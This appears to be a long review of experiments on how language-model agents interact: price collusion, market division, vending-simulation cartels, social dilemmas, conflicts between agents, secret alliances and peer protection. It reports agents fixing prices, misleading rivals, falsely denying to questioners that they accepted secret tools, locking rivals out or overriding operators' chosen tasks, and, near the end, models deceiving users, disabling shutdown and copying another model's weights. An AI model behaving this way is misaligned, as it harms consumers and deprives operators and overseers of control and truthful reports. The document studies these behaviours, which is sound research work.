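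The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, which is 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was 27.19, only 43% of the way from the competitive profit of 22.29 to the monopoly profit of 33.75. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every round, each would have earned about 32.5 under the demand formula. Some sellers must therefore have charged more than the monopoly price or set very different prices from their rivals. Error accounts for part of the result, but not all of it, since profits were still higher than under competition.

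Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano et al. did, would help to separate the explanations, because averages over ordinary rounds can hide a strong reaction to a rare, deep cut. If the rival does not react at all, the high price is a habit or a mistake. If the rival reacts so mildly that the first agent still profits from the cut, the high price will last only until an agent tries undercutting. The arrangement is stable in the sense the theory requires only if the first agent loses more from the rival's reaction than it gained from the cut.

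### More sellers, with and without a private channel

Most experiments use two sellers, and the condition for stable collusion becomes stricter with each additional seller. Anthropic's pricing experiment, which had up to eight agents, is therefore a useful test of collusion in larger groups. In one version, the agents had a private channel. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each seller would cover. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

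Agents without a private channel matched prices through the public listings. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but matching prices do not prove it, because sellers with equal costs would also charge equal, though lower, prices under full competition. Anthropic's account gives neither the price levels nor the number of runs. Anthropic also attributes the pattern to agents that tend to act alike, so the matching may be only correlated behaviour. The evidence from the private channel is stronger because the agents put their agreement in writing.

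Tacit coordination can also arise between businesses at different levels of a market. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026), who studied platforms and sellers that serve AI shopping agents. The platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the shopping agents' biases and harmed consumers. A regulator that looked only for agreements between rival sellers would miss this coordination.

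### Dividing up a market

Firms that sell several products can collude by leaving each product to a different firm. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, found that firms run by language models did this in a Cournot market without being told to and without communicating directly.

Their market had two firms and two goods. The price of each good was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the total amount produced. In the main case, each firm could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the cheap good was a different one for each firm. With those numbers, the firms' choices lead to the following results:

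| | Output of each firm's cheap good | Output of its other good | Price of each good | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Perfect division of the market | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |

*Institutional AI*, which used the same market, reports that the firms specialised almost completely in all ten runs with these costs. But they often produced more than a monopolist would, and frequently settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other.

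If both firms did that, the price of each good would be 57.5, lower than in the competitive equilibrium. Each firm would earn about 1,438, slightly less than by competing. So the firms could have divided the market without harming buyers or helping themselves. Specialisation is also not suspicious in itself, since each firm concentrated on what it could make more cheaply. To show harmful collusion in this market, researchers need to examine prices and profits as well as which firm makes which good.

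This complicates the results of *Institutional AI*, which scores collusion mainly by market structure. The score ranges from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) and depends on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated the production of each good is, compared with the competitive equilibrium. By the paper's thresholds, the split of 80 to 5 would count as severe.

The study compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs each. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored the market and imposed penalties. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs.

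| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The ban made almost no difference on average, but its effect varied by model. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as matching ones, so the result does not depend on firms running the same model.

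The monitoring program used fixed rules instead of a language model. It checked for signs such as high concentration or firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time. It first issued a public warning. Further violations brought fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and eventually suspension from the market. Firms could regain good standing by restoring competition.

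Penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable, whatever an agent's attitude to the rules. They work if the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size at least equals the gain from colluding. In the market above, perfect division raises a firm's profit by about 356 per round. A 35% fine would cost the firm 630, so it would deter a profit-maximising firm if the chance of incurring it were at least 56%. At the 100% rate, a chance of about 20% would be enough.

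The monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. Collusion fell because of continual enforcement, not the threat alone, and an operator would have to keep that enforcement up.

Two features of the design may make the penalties look more effective than they were. The monitor punished high concentration and specialisation, which the score also measures. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents could learn to stay below the monitor's thresholds while keeping prices high. The agents also received a notice every round explaining what the monitor was checking and how to recover from a penalty, which might have changed their behaviour even without fines. The firms' total profit was 16% lower than in the runs without rules, but fines account for some of the drop, so it does not show how much buyers gained.

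### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In all these markets, an agent chooses only prices or quantities. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, the agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, keeps the machine stocked and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

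In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in a simulated market. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 told a rival that it was already coordinating prices with another seller, and proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also steered rivals to expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3, and that several simulated months later the agent denied misdirecting anyone.

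Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the model's tests and known problems. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of one such card, lists price collusion, deception and false claims among the model's problems, and links them to a stronger motivation to win by any means. The same model set a record of $8,017 in the version without competitors.

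Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved similarly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, partly explains why. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, and it removed this training for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned much less. At the highest effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, the final balance fell from $10,937 to $2,992. At a lower setting, it fell from $7,971 to $5,787. Anthropic attributes the worse results to the new model being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted supplier prices about twice as high.

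This before-and-after comparison is valuable because few developers have publicly traced collusive or deceptive behaviour to a particular kind of training. But the two models may differ in other ways, so it does not isolate the effect of that training. Andon Labs also offers another explanation for part of the loss at the highest setting, where Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often and so probably forgot more.

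Removing the training that Anthropic blamed did not end the price-fixing. The system card states that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour seen in earlier models. In its own post, dated the same day, Andon Labs also reported no deception. However, it found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors. In one case the agent considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed price. The training therefore seems to explain the lying better than the cartels, which agents in much simpler markets also form without it.

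Less than two weeks later, another model reversed some of the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

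Anthropic had said in May that it was working on new business training that would preserve honest behaviour. It is unclear whether such training contributed to Fable 5's conduct. The model finished behind both competitors in the Arena.

Fable 5's reasoning shows that an agent can know a rule and still not follow it. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety* describes a case in which the agent openly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so a monitor that read only the emails would have recorded a refusal.

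These simulations have weaknesses as evidence about real businesses. The score rewards only money, and the agents can easily contact their rivals. Many agents also notice that they are in a simulation, and some use this to justify what they do. They might be more careful with real customers. But Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down unethical actions mainly to avoid penalties in the game, so there is little reason to expect restraint where penalties are unlikely.

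Cartels among AI agents can also break down when their own members break the deal. In a July 2026 round of a simulated vending competition, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents began to coordinate prices when they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It finished first with about $7,400, according to TechFeed, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

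## Experiments with social dilemmas and shared resources

Customers gain when a cartel like the one in the vending competition breaks down. In many other settings, people want agents to keep cooperating, for example when several agents share a fishery, a budget or a computer. Researchers study such settings with social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone holds back than if everyone is selfish.

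### Three test designs

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players face the same choice as sellers A and B in every round, and each sees what the other did.

In a public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the players, including those who gave nothing. With seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If one player keeps its tokens while the other six give all of theirs, that player ends with about 47 and the others end with about 27. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 20.

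The third design is a shared resource that collapses if the players overuse it. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the players leave doubles by the next month. Five players can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 15 tonnes, only 25 remain, which grow to 50, and the players empty the lake when they try to take 15 tonnes each again.

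The same three kinds of behaviour look different in each game's data:

| | Cooperation | Free-riding | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperating in most rounds | Defecting against a player that has been cooperating | Defecting after the other player defects |
| Public goods game | Contributing most of one's tokens | Contributing little while others pay | Contributing less, or paying to fine low contributors |
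| Shared resource | Taking no more than a sustainable share | Taking more while others hold back | Taking more after others overuse it |

In the group games, a player that retaliates by giving less or taking more also hurts the players that cooperated. Some experiments therefore let players fine specific other players.

### Retaliation and the last round

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got none. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperated, and also with a copy of itself. But when a program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in all nine. In these pairings it played like the grim trigger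 strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects.

GPT-4's severity depended on the prompt. It began to cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. When the prompt instead revealed that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

Theory predicts that cooperation also depends on how likely the players are to meet again. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this in seven tournaments, using the same payoffs as the table for sellers A and B. Under those payoffs, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. In most tournaments, two language models competed with ten classic strategies, and after each of five phases the more successful players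 gained copies while the others lost them. The prompts included the chance that the match would end and an instruction to maximise the model's score.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini stopped cooperating, which is the better strategy in theory when matches are that short. Its copies increased from 2 to 16 of the 24 players, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had no copies left by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the contrast between the two models.

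A player that wants only points should defect in an announced last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that some recent models do and others don't. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% until the ninth, but never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost 100% and still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training made cooperation an end in itself for its models, but grants that they may not apply end-of-game reasoning to this choice. An operator who looked only at average cooperation would miss Gemini's consistent defection in the last round.

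### Free-riding by reasoning models

Two studies in 2025 reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often cooperate less than conventional ones. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran each model 100 times in one-shot games. The percentages show how often it cooperated:

| Conventional and reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
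|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the number of reasoning steps in GPT-4o alone. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with no extra steps to 33% with fifteen. This is better evidence than the comparison with o1 that reasoning itself affects cooperation, though GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one trial the last step was to ensure its own self-interest. Claude's results show that reasoning doesn't always have a large effect.

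The researchers then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. But groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. An operator choosing an agent by its individual score would therefore pick o1, even though it lowers the group's earnings.

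Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran the seven-player public goods game described above for 15 rounds. In each round, agents could also choose to join a group whose members could reward or fine one another. The prompts gave the agents no goal. Conventional models never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people gave in the experiment that inspired the design. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode 69% and 51% of the time.

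OpenAI's o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at the medium one and 30% of the time at the high one, so more reasoning did not steadily increase free-riding. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run. People had mostly enforced cooperation with fines, but all the models preferred rewards, so it is unclear how well their cooperation would survive a determined free-rider.

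### Whether more capable models cooperate more

The 2025 pattern does not hold in its original form for newer models. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. In one-shot dilemmas, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned. The researchers speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models.

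GPT-4o, the oldest model in the group, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but it free-rode in about 80% of public goods games. In Li and Shirado's study, it had cooperated in 96% of such games. Tewolde and colleagues asked it both to reason and to maximise its own points, and either instruction could explain much of the difference.

The models that defected in one-shot games often cooperated once the rules made it worthwhile. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged:

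- 0.07 in one-shot games;
- 0.59 when they met the same players repeatedly;
- 0.23 to 0.32 when they met new players each round and could see their records;
- 0.70 when they could let a mediator with a published rule choose for them;
- 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay one another according to what each did.

All of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation in theory. The weak result for reputation suggests that it may not sustain cooperation well in open markets, where an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice.

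In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, some newer models cooperated less than their predecessors and others cooperated more. Cooperation fell from 50% to 6% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% to 57% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's larger models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%. Greater capability might explain some of this gap, but part of it may come from the models' opponents, because the larger models played only against fixed programs, with one trial per pairing, whereas the small ones also played against other language models.

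More capable models therefore do not reliably cooperate more or less. Affonso found that the 25 models differed little in how well they coordinated or reasoned strategically, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Capability seems to help an agent recognize when cooperation benefits it, but its training and instructions largely determine how it acts when cooperation does not. Companies have since released newer models, and the study's trends cannot be used to predict how they behave.

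The same model can cooperate often in one study and rarely in another. Llama 3.3 70B, the top contributor in the public goods game, also cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), whether it saw no past rounds or 80. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 22% after its partner had defected. A cooperation rate describes a model under a particular prompt and set of rules, so treating it as a fixed trait of the model is risky.

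### Resources that collapse

The standard test with a shared resource is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each month, agents decide simultaneously how much to take, then talk freely. A game lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the resource collapses (*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Only a small fraction of the models originally tested kept the resource from collapsing. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of what they took. This is closer to a mistake than to deliberate free-riding, so one might expect better reasoning to fix it.

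Newer models still have this problem. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, and did not let them talk. Under an ordinary prompt, the fishery lasted an average of 5.6 of the 12 months. Under one of the more elaborate prompts, which asked agents to infer the others' intentions and complement them, it lasted only 3.5 months.

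Agents can also recognise a remedy and fail to adopt it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote rules for their fishery as short computer programs and voted on them. In some versions of the experiment, the lake could not feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws to remove members but almost never passed them. Few people would want agents to expel one another more easily, but the result shows that agents' ability to propose a solution is weak evidence that the group will carry it out.

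### Familiar games in disguise

The prisoner's dilemma is discussed widely in language models' training data, so the models might be repeating textbook answers when they play it. Tewolde and colleagues suspect something similar, because the models they tested did better in that game than in the other dilemmas.

Changing how a game is presented makes little difference to how the models play. Akata and colleagues changed the option labels and their order, replaced points with dollars or coins, and added two cover stories, but GPT-4 remained just as unforgiving in nearly every version. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a narrative, and Llama 3.3 70B still largely cooperated while o1-mini still defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the chance of another round rules out simple recall of training material. Their argument is less convincing, because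 textbooks also explain that short games favour defection.

Changing the story around a shared resource had a much larger effect. GovSim can present the same problem as fishing, grazing a common pasture, or factories polluting a river. Under the ordinary prompt, Yuan and colleagues' agents made the resource last 5.6 months as a fishery, 2.6 as a pasture and 1.4 as a river. Overfishing is a stock example of this dilemma, which may have helped the agents recognise it, but Yuan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

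A prompt that lists every payoff still describes the whole game after the labels change. In a resource game, the agent has to work out what restraint is worth, and the story can help or hinder it. The pricing agents that charged far too much when their task became a symbolic maths problem also suggest that framing affects how well agents reason. Reciting memorised answers therefore does not explain all the results, but good behaviour in a textbook game is weak evidence of how a purchasing or scheduling agent will behave. A test should use the wording and tools that the agent will meet at work.

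### Agents that act alike

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time, even when nothing rewards them for it. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments produced several examples. Of 30 agents, 18 chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

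The same tendency can do harm when agents compete for something limited. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents sharply reduced their total reward when they all defected in the same round. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

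The agents' choice of the same branch name is the clearest evidence that being identical itself affected their behaviour, because an agent gains nothing by choosing a name that others are using. Incentives could explain more of the other two results. Different models might also defect together in a last round they all know about, and Anthropic does not say in which round its agents defected. In the job queue, each agent has a reason to ask more often when the others do, so a mixed group might have flooded it too. Identical agents, however, lack the variety that might lead a few of them to hold back.

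Yuan and colleagues measured how using identical agents can help in one task and hurt in another. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight targets without sending messages. They succeeded in 96.7% of runs when both had to choose a target in the same step to collect it. When exactly one had to choose it, they kept choosing the same target and succeeded in only 40.7% of runs.

Adding randomness cannot fully solve this. If both agents choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight, however those probabilities are set. To finish in the minimum of four steps they must avoid a collision every time, as the number of targets falls from eight to six, four and two. The best possible chance of that is

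7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

Randomness also makes the agents worse at choosing the same target when they need to. Asking each agent to predict the other's move raised success to 72.7% when they had to choose different targets but lowered it to 86.7% when they had to choose the same one.

A better prompt instructed each agent to work out whether the task called for matching or splitting up, then plan for the whole team. The labels "Leader" and "Follower" showed the two agents which part of the plan to take. The agents still reasoned alike, but this now led them to the same division of work. Success rose to 99.3% when they had to split up and 100% when they had to match. With the same method in GovSim, the resource lasted an average of 10.2 of the 12 months across the three stories.

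## Experiments with conflicting orders, lying peers and secret advantages

The labels "Leader" and "Follower" helped Yuan and colleagues' agents because both agents wanted the same result. Agents with incompatible orders can't all succeed, however well they divide the work, so they have to fight, give way or make a deal.

### Three copies, three languages

Anthropic created such a conflict in its code-migration experiment, which it modelled on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Each agent had its own machine, but the original program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

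Regardless of which model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although each was only following its own orders. They used increasingly aggressive methods to undo and block one another's work and protect their own, and some disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds by outcome. In a settlement by force, one agent locks the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one give up. In a truce, all three agree on a way to end the conflict. The remaining episodes were still unsettled after four hours.

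Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, locking the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic points out that more capable models can take forceful action faster. If the program had been serving customers, the lockout might have caused harm before the truce.

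Agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. Telling every agent about the others' orders at the start would test this. If Sonnet 4.6 then made peace, the misunderstanding caused the fighting; otherwise, the incompatible orders were enough to cause it.

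### Peace at the operators' expense

Some Mythos 5 agents held performance contests, which count as truces under Anthropic's definition because all three agents agreed to them. The agents were identical and their orders were equally valid, so none had a better reason than the others to give way until a contest produced a measured result. In one episode, the agents working in Go and TypeScript lost to the one working in Rust and handed the program over to it.

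Two of the three agents had bargained away the tasks their operators gave them. The contest measured performance, but an operator might have chosen Go because its staff know how to maintain it. An agent that sees only the code can't take that into account. The Rust agent had looked for rules that favoured its own language, and in its reasoning it described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled".

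An endless fight can be worse for the operators than a contest, because it may leave nobody with a working program. A lockout, like a contest, gives only one of them the language they asked for. The problem with a contest is that the agents make a decision that belongs to the people they work for. If the agents instead stop, leave the program alone and ask a human, the operators can still choose. A test that records both endings as truces doesn't distinguish between them, so the 98% shows that Mythos 5 agents are good at ending conflicts with one another, but not how often they left the decision to people.

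### Offers of an unfair advantage

Anthropic's agents could not choose whether a conflict would arise. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, instead offered agents a secret advantage over their rivals and let them decline it.

The experiments used two games with four players each. In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if nobody clears pollution from a river, and they can briefly freeze one another.

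One player was offered either a private channel to one other player or strategic hints for the two of them. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. If the player accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that the tool was unfair but accepted it for the strategic benefit.

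Their refusals depended on the wording. Zeng and Rudzicz also wrote a neutral offer, which still described the tool as private and exclusive but left out the language about unfairness and working against others. They later tested four newer models too. The table shows how often seven of the sixteen models accepted in Liar's Bar:

| | Channel, called unfair | Hints, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
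|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A private channel between two of four competitors is equally unfair whether or not anyone calls it unfair, and someone recruiting agents into a cartel would probably not call it that. A test that offers the channel only when describing it as unfair would therefore pass agents that a recruiter could easily persuade.

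When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to 16% or less in the eight larger models of the main experiment, though three of the four small ones still accepted more than half the time. In the simulated markets of *Institutional AI*, by contrast, a written ban on collusion made almost no difference. This may be because accepting a tool is a single, clearly marked decision, while firms can drift into dividing a market through many small changes in output.

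An agent may refuse an unfair tool for reasons other than an objection to cheating. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered fair tools that every player could use, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them all, so it distinguished between fair and unfair tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well.

### One refusal can block an alliance

How often a model colludes depends partly on which other models are in the group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked many alliances that other models wanted, because an alliance needed two willing members. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. DeepSeek-R1's offers succeeded 5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually chose GPT-4.1 instead, and 97% of its offers succeeded.

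One honest member isn't a reliable safeguard for operators, though. In the experiment, a player whose partner declined couldn't ask anyone else, but an agent in a real market could approach another competitor. The model that refused might also have joined if the invitation had been more neutral.

Zeng and Rudzicz used four small open models to test the effects of alliances. In Liar's Bar, players with a private channel challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% in games without secret tools, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. They bluffed only slightly more often and gained mainly by not challenging each other. About three-quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. In Cleanup, the scores of players outside the alliance largely stopped growing. The hints told players to spare their partners, so the results from the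 private channel are better evidence of what agents will arrange by themselves.

The researchers then asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. When the agents knew the questioner could check the record, they almost always told the truth. When the questioner would see only their answer, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time, GPT-5.5 denied accepting the channel in 47% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Across all conditions, the agents falsely denied accepting a secret tool 72 times, and in 65 of these cases they had also kept the tool.

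Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools as well, so its answers may not be an attempt to hide collusion in particular. Either way, operators need to check the system's own records rather than rely on the agent's account. A penalty for having accepted did not consistently make denials more common. With the penalty, GPT-5.5's denials about the channel fell to 13%, though each of these figures is based on only 15 cases.

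### Scouts that lie

Agents also need to recognise when another agent is deceiving them. Anthropic tested this by giving one agent ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which route to take. Its information came from four scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

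The agent could still find out, because the scouts' reports overlapped. Suppose one scout reports that a road is fast and two others say it is slow. The agent can't yet be sure who is right, but if the same scout contradicts the others again on the next road, the agent has good reason to ignore that scout from then on. Anthropic compared the agents with two policies, a simple one that averages all the reports and one that drops a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it.

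As the lying scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models came closer to the best possible score, and the models ranked in the same order in every scenario.

The scouts were scripts, so they couldn't adapt. A scheming agent might tell the truth until a lie was valuable enough, or lie only about things that no other scout could see. So even Mythos 5's result may overstate how well an agent would cope with a clever liar. The weaker models' results are more informative, because those agents had trouble with an opponent that did nothing to avoid detection.

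Making agents more suspicious creates other problems. Groups of agents also fail by ignoring a member who is right, and Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical in general would worsen that failure. Training Opus 4.7 to resist hostile agents also contributed to its dishonesty.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

Agents can also side with one another without being offered anything. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model. Their methods included deceiving the user, disabling the shutdown and copying the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another location.

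This differs from the alliances in Liar's Bar, where each member gained from the other's help. Here the protected model might never detect the help or return it. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another in their training text. They also mention a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

These explanations predict different behaviour when a model is told to delete an irreplaceable archive or close a person's account. A model that dislikes causing harm should resist these orders too, whereas one that favours other AI systems in particular should resist them less. An operator would also need different remedies, since an agent that objects to any irreversible deletion might accept a shutdown that people could later undo.

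The finding matters most where one AI system supervises another. The researchers warn that agents may be less likely to recommend a shutdown or report a failure. A company that uses one model to check another could then receive favourable reports because the checker has information about the consequences of an unfavourable one. Withholding that information might help, but the models could often infer it.

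### Simulated towns

In May 2026 the company Emergence AI published the results of Emergence World, an experiment in which groups of agents lived in simulated towns for up to 15 days. The agents could work, talk, vote, make laws, steal, attack one another and set fire to buildings. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes five towns. Four each ran a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth had a mixture. All ten Grok agents were dead within four days. All ten GPT-5-mini agents also died, but with little violence. The Gemini agents all survived, despite extreme violence. In the mixed town, three agents survived, and Euronews (2026) reports 352 crimes.

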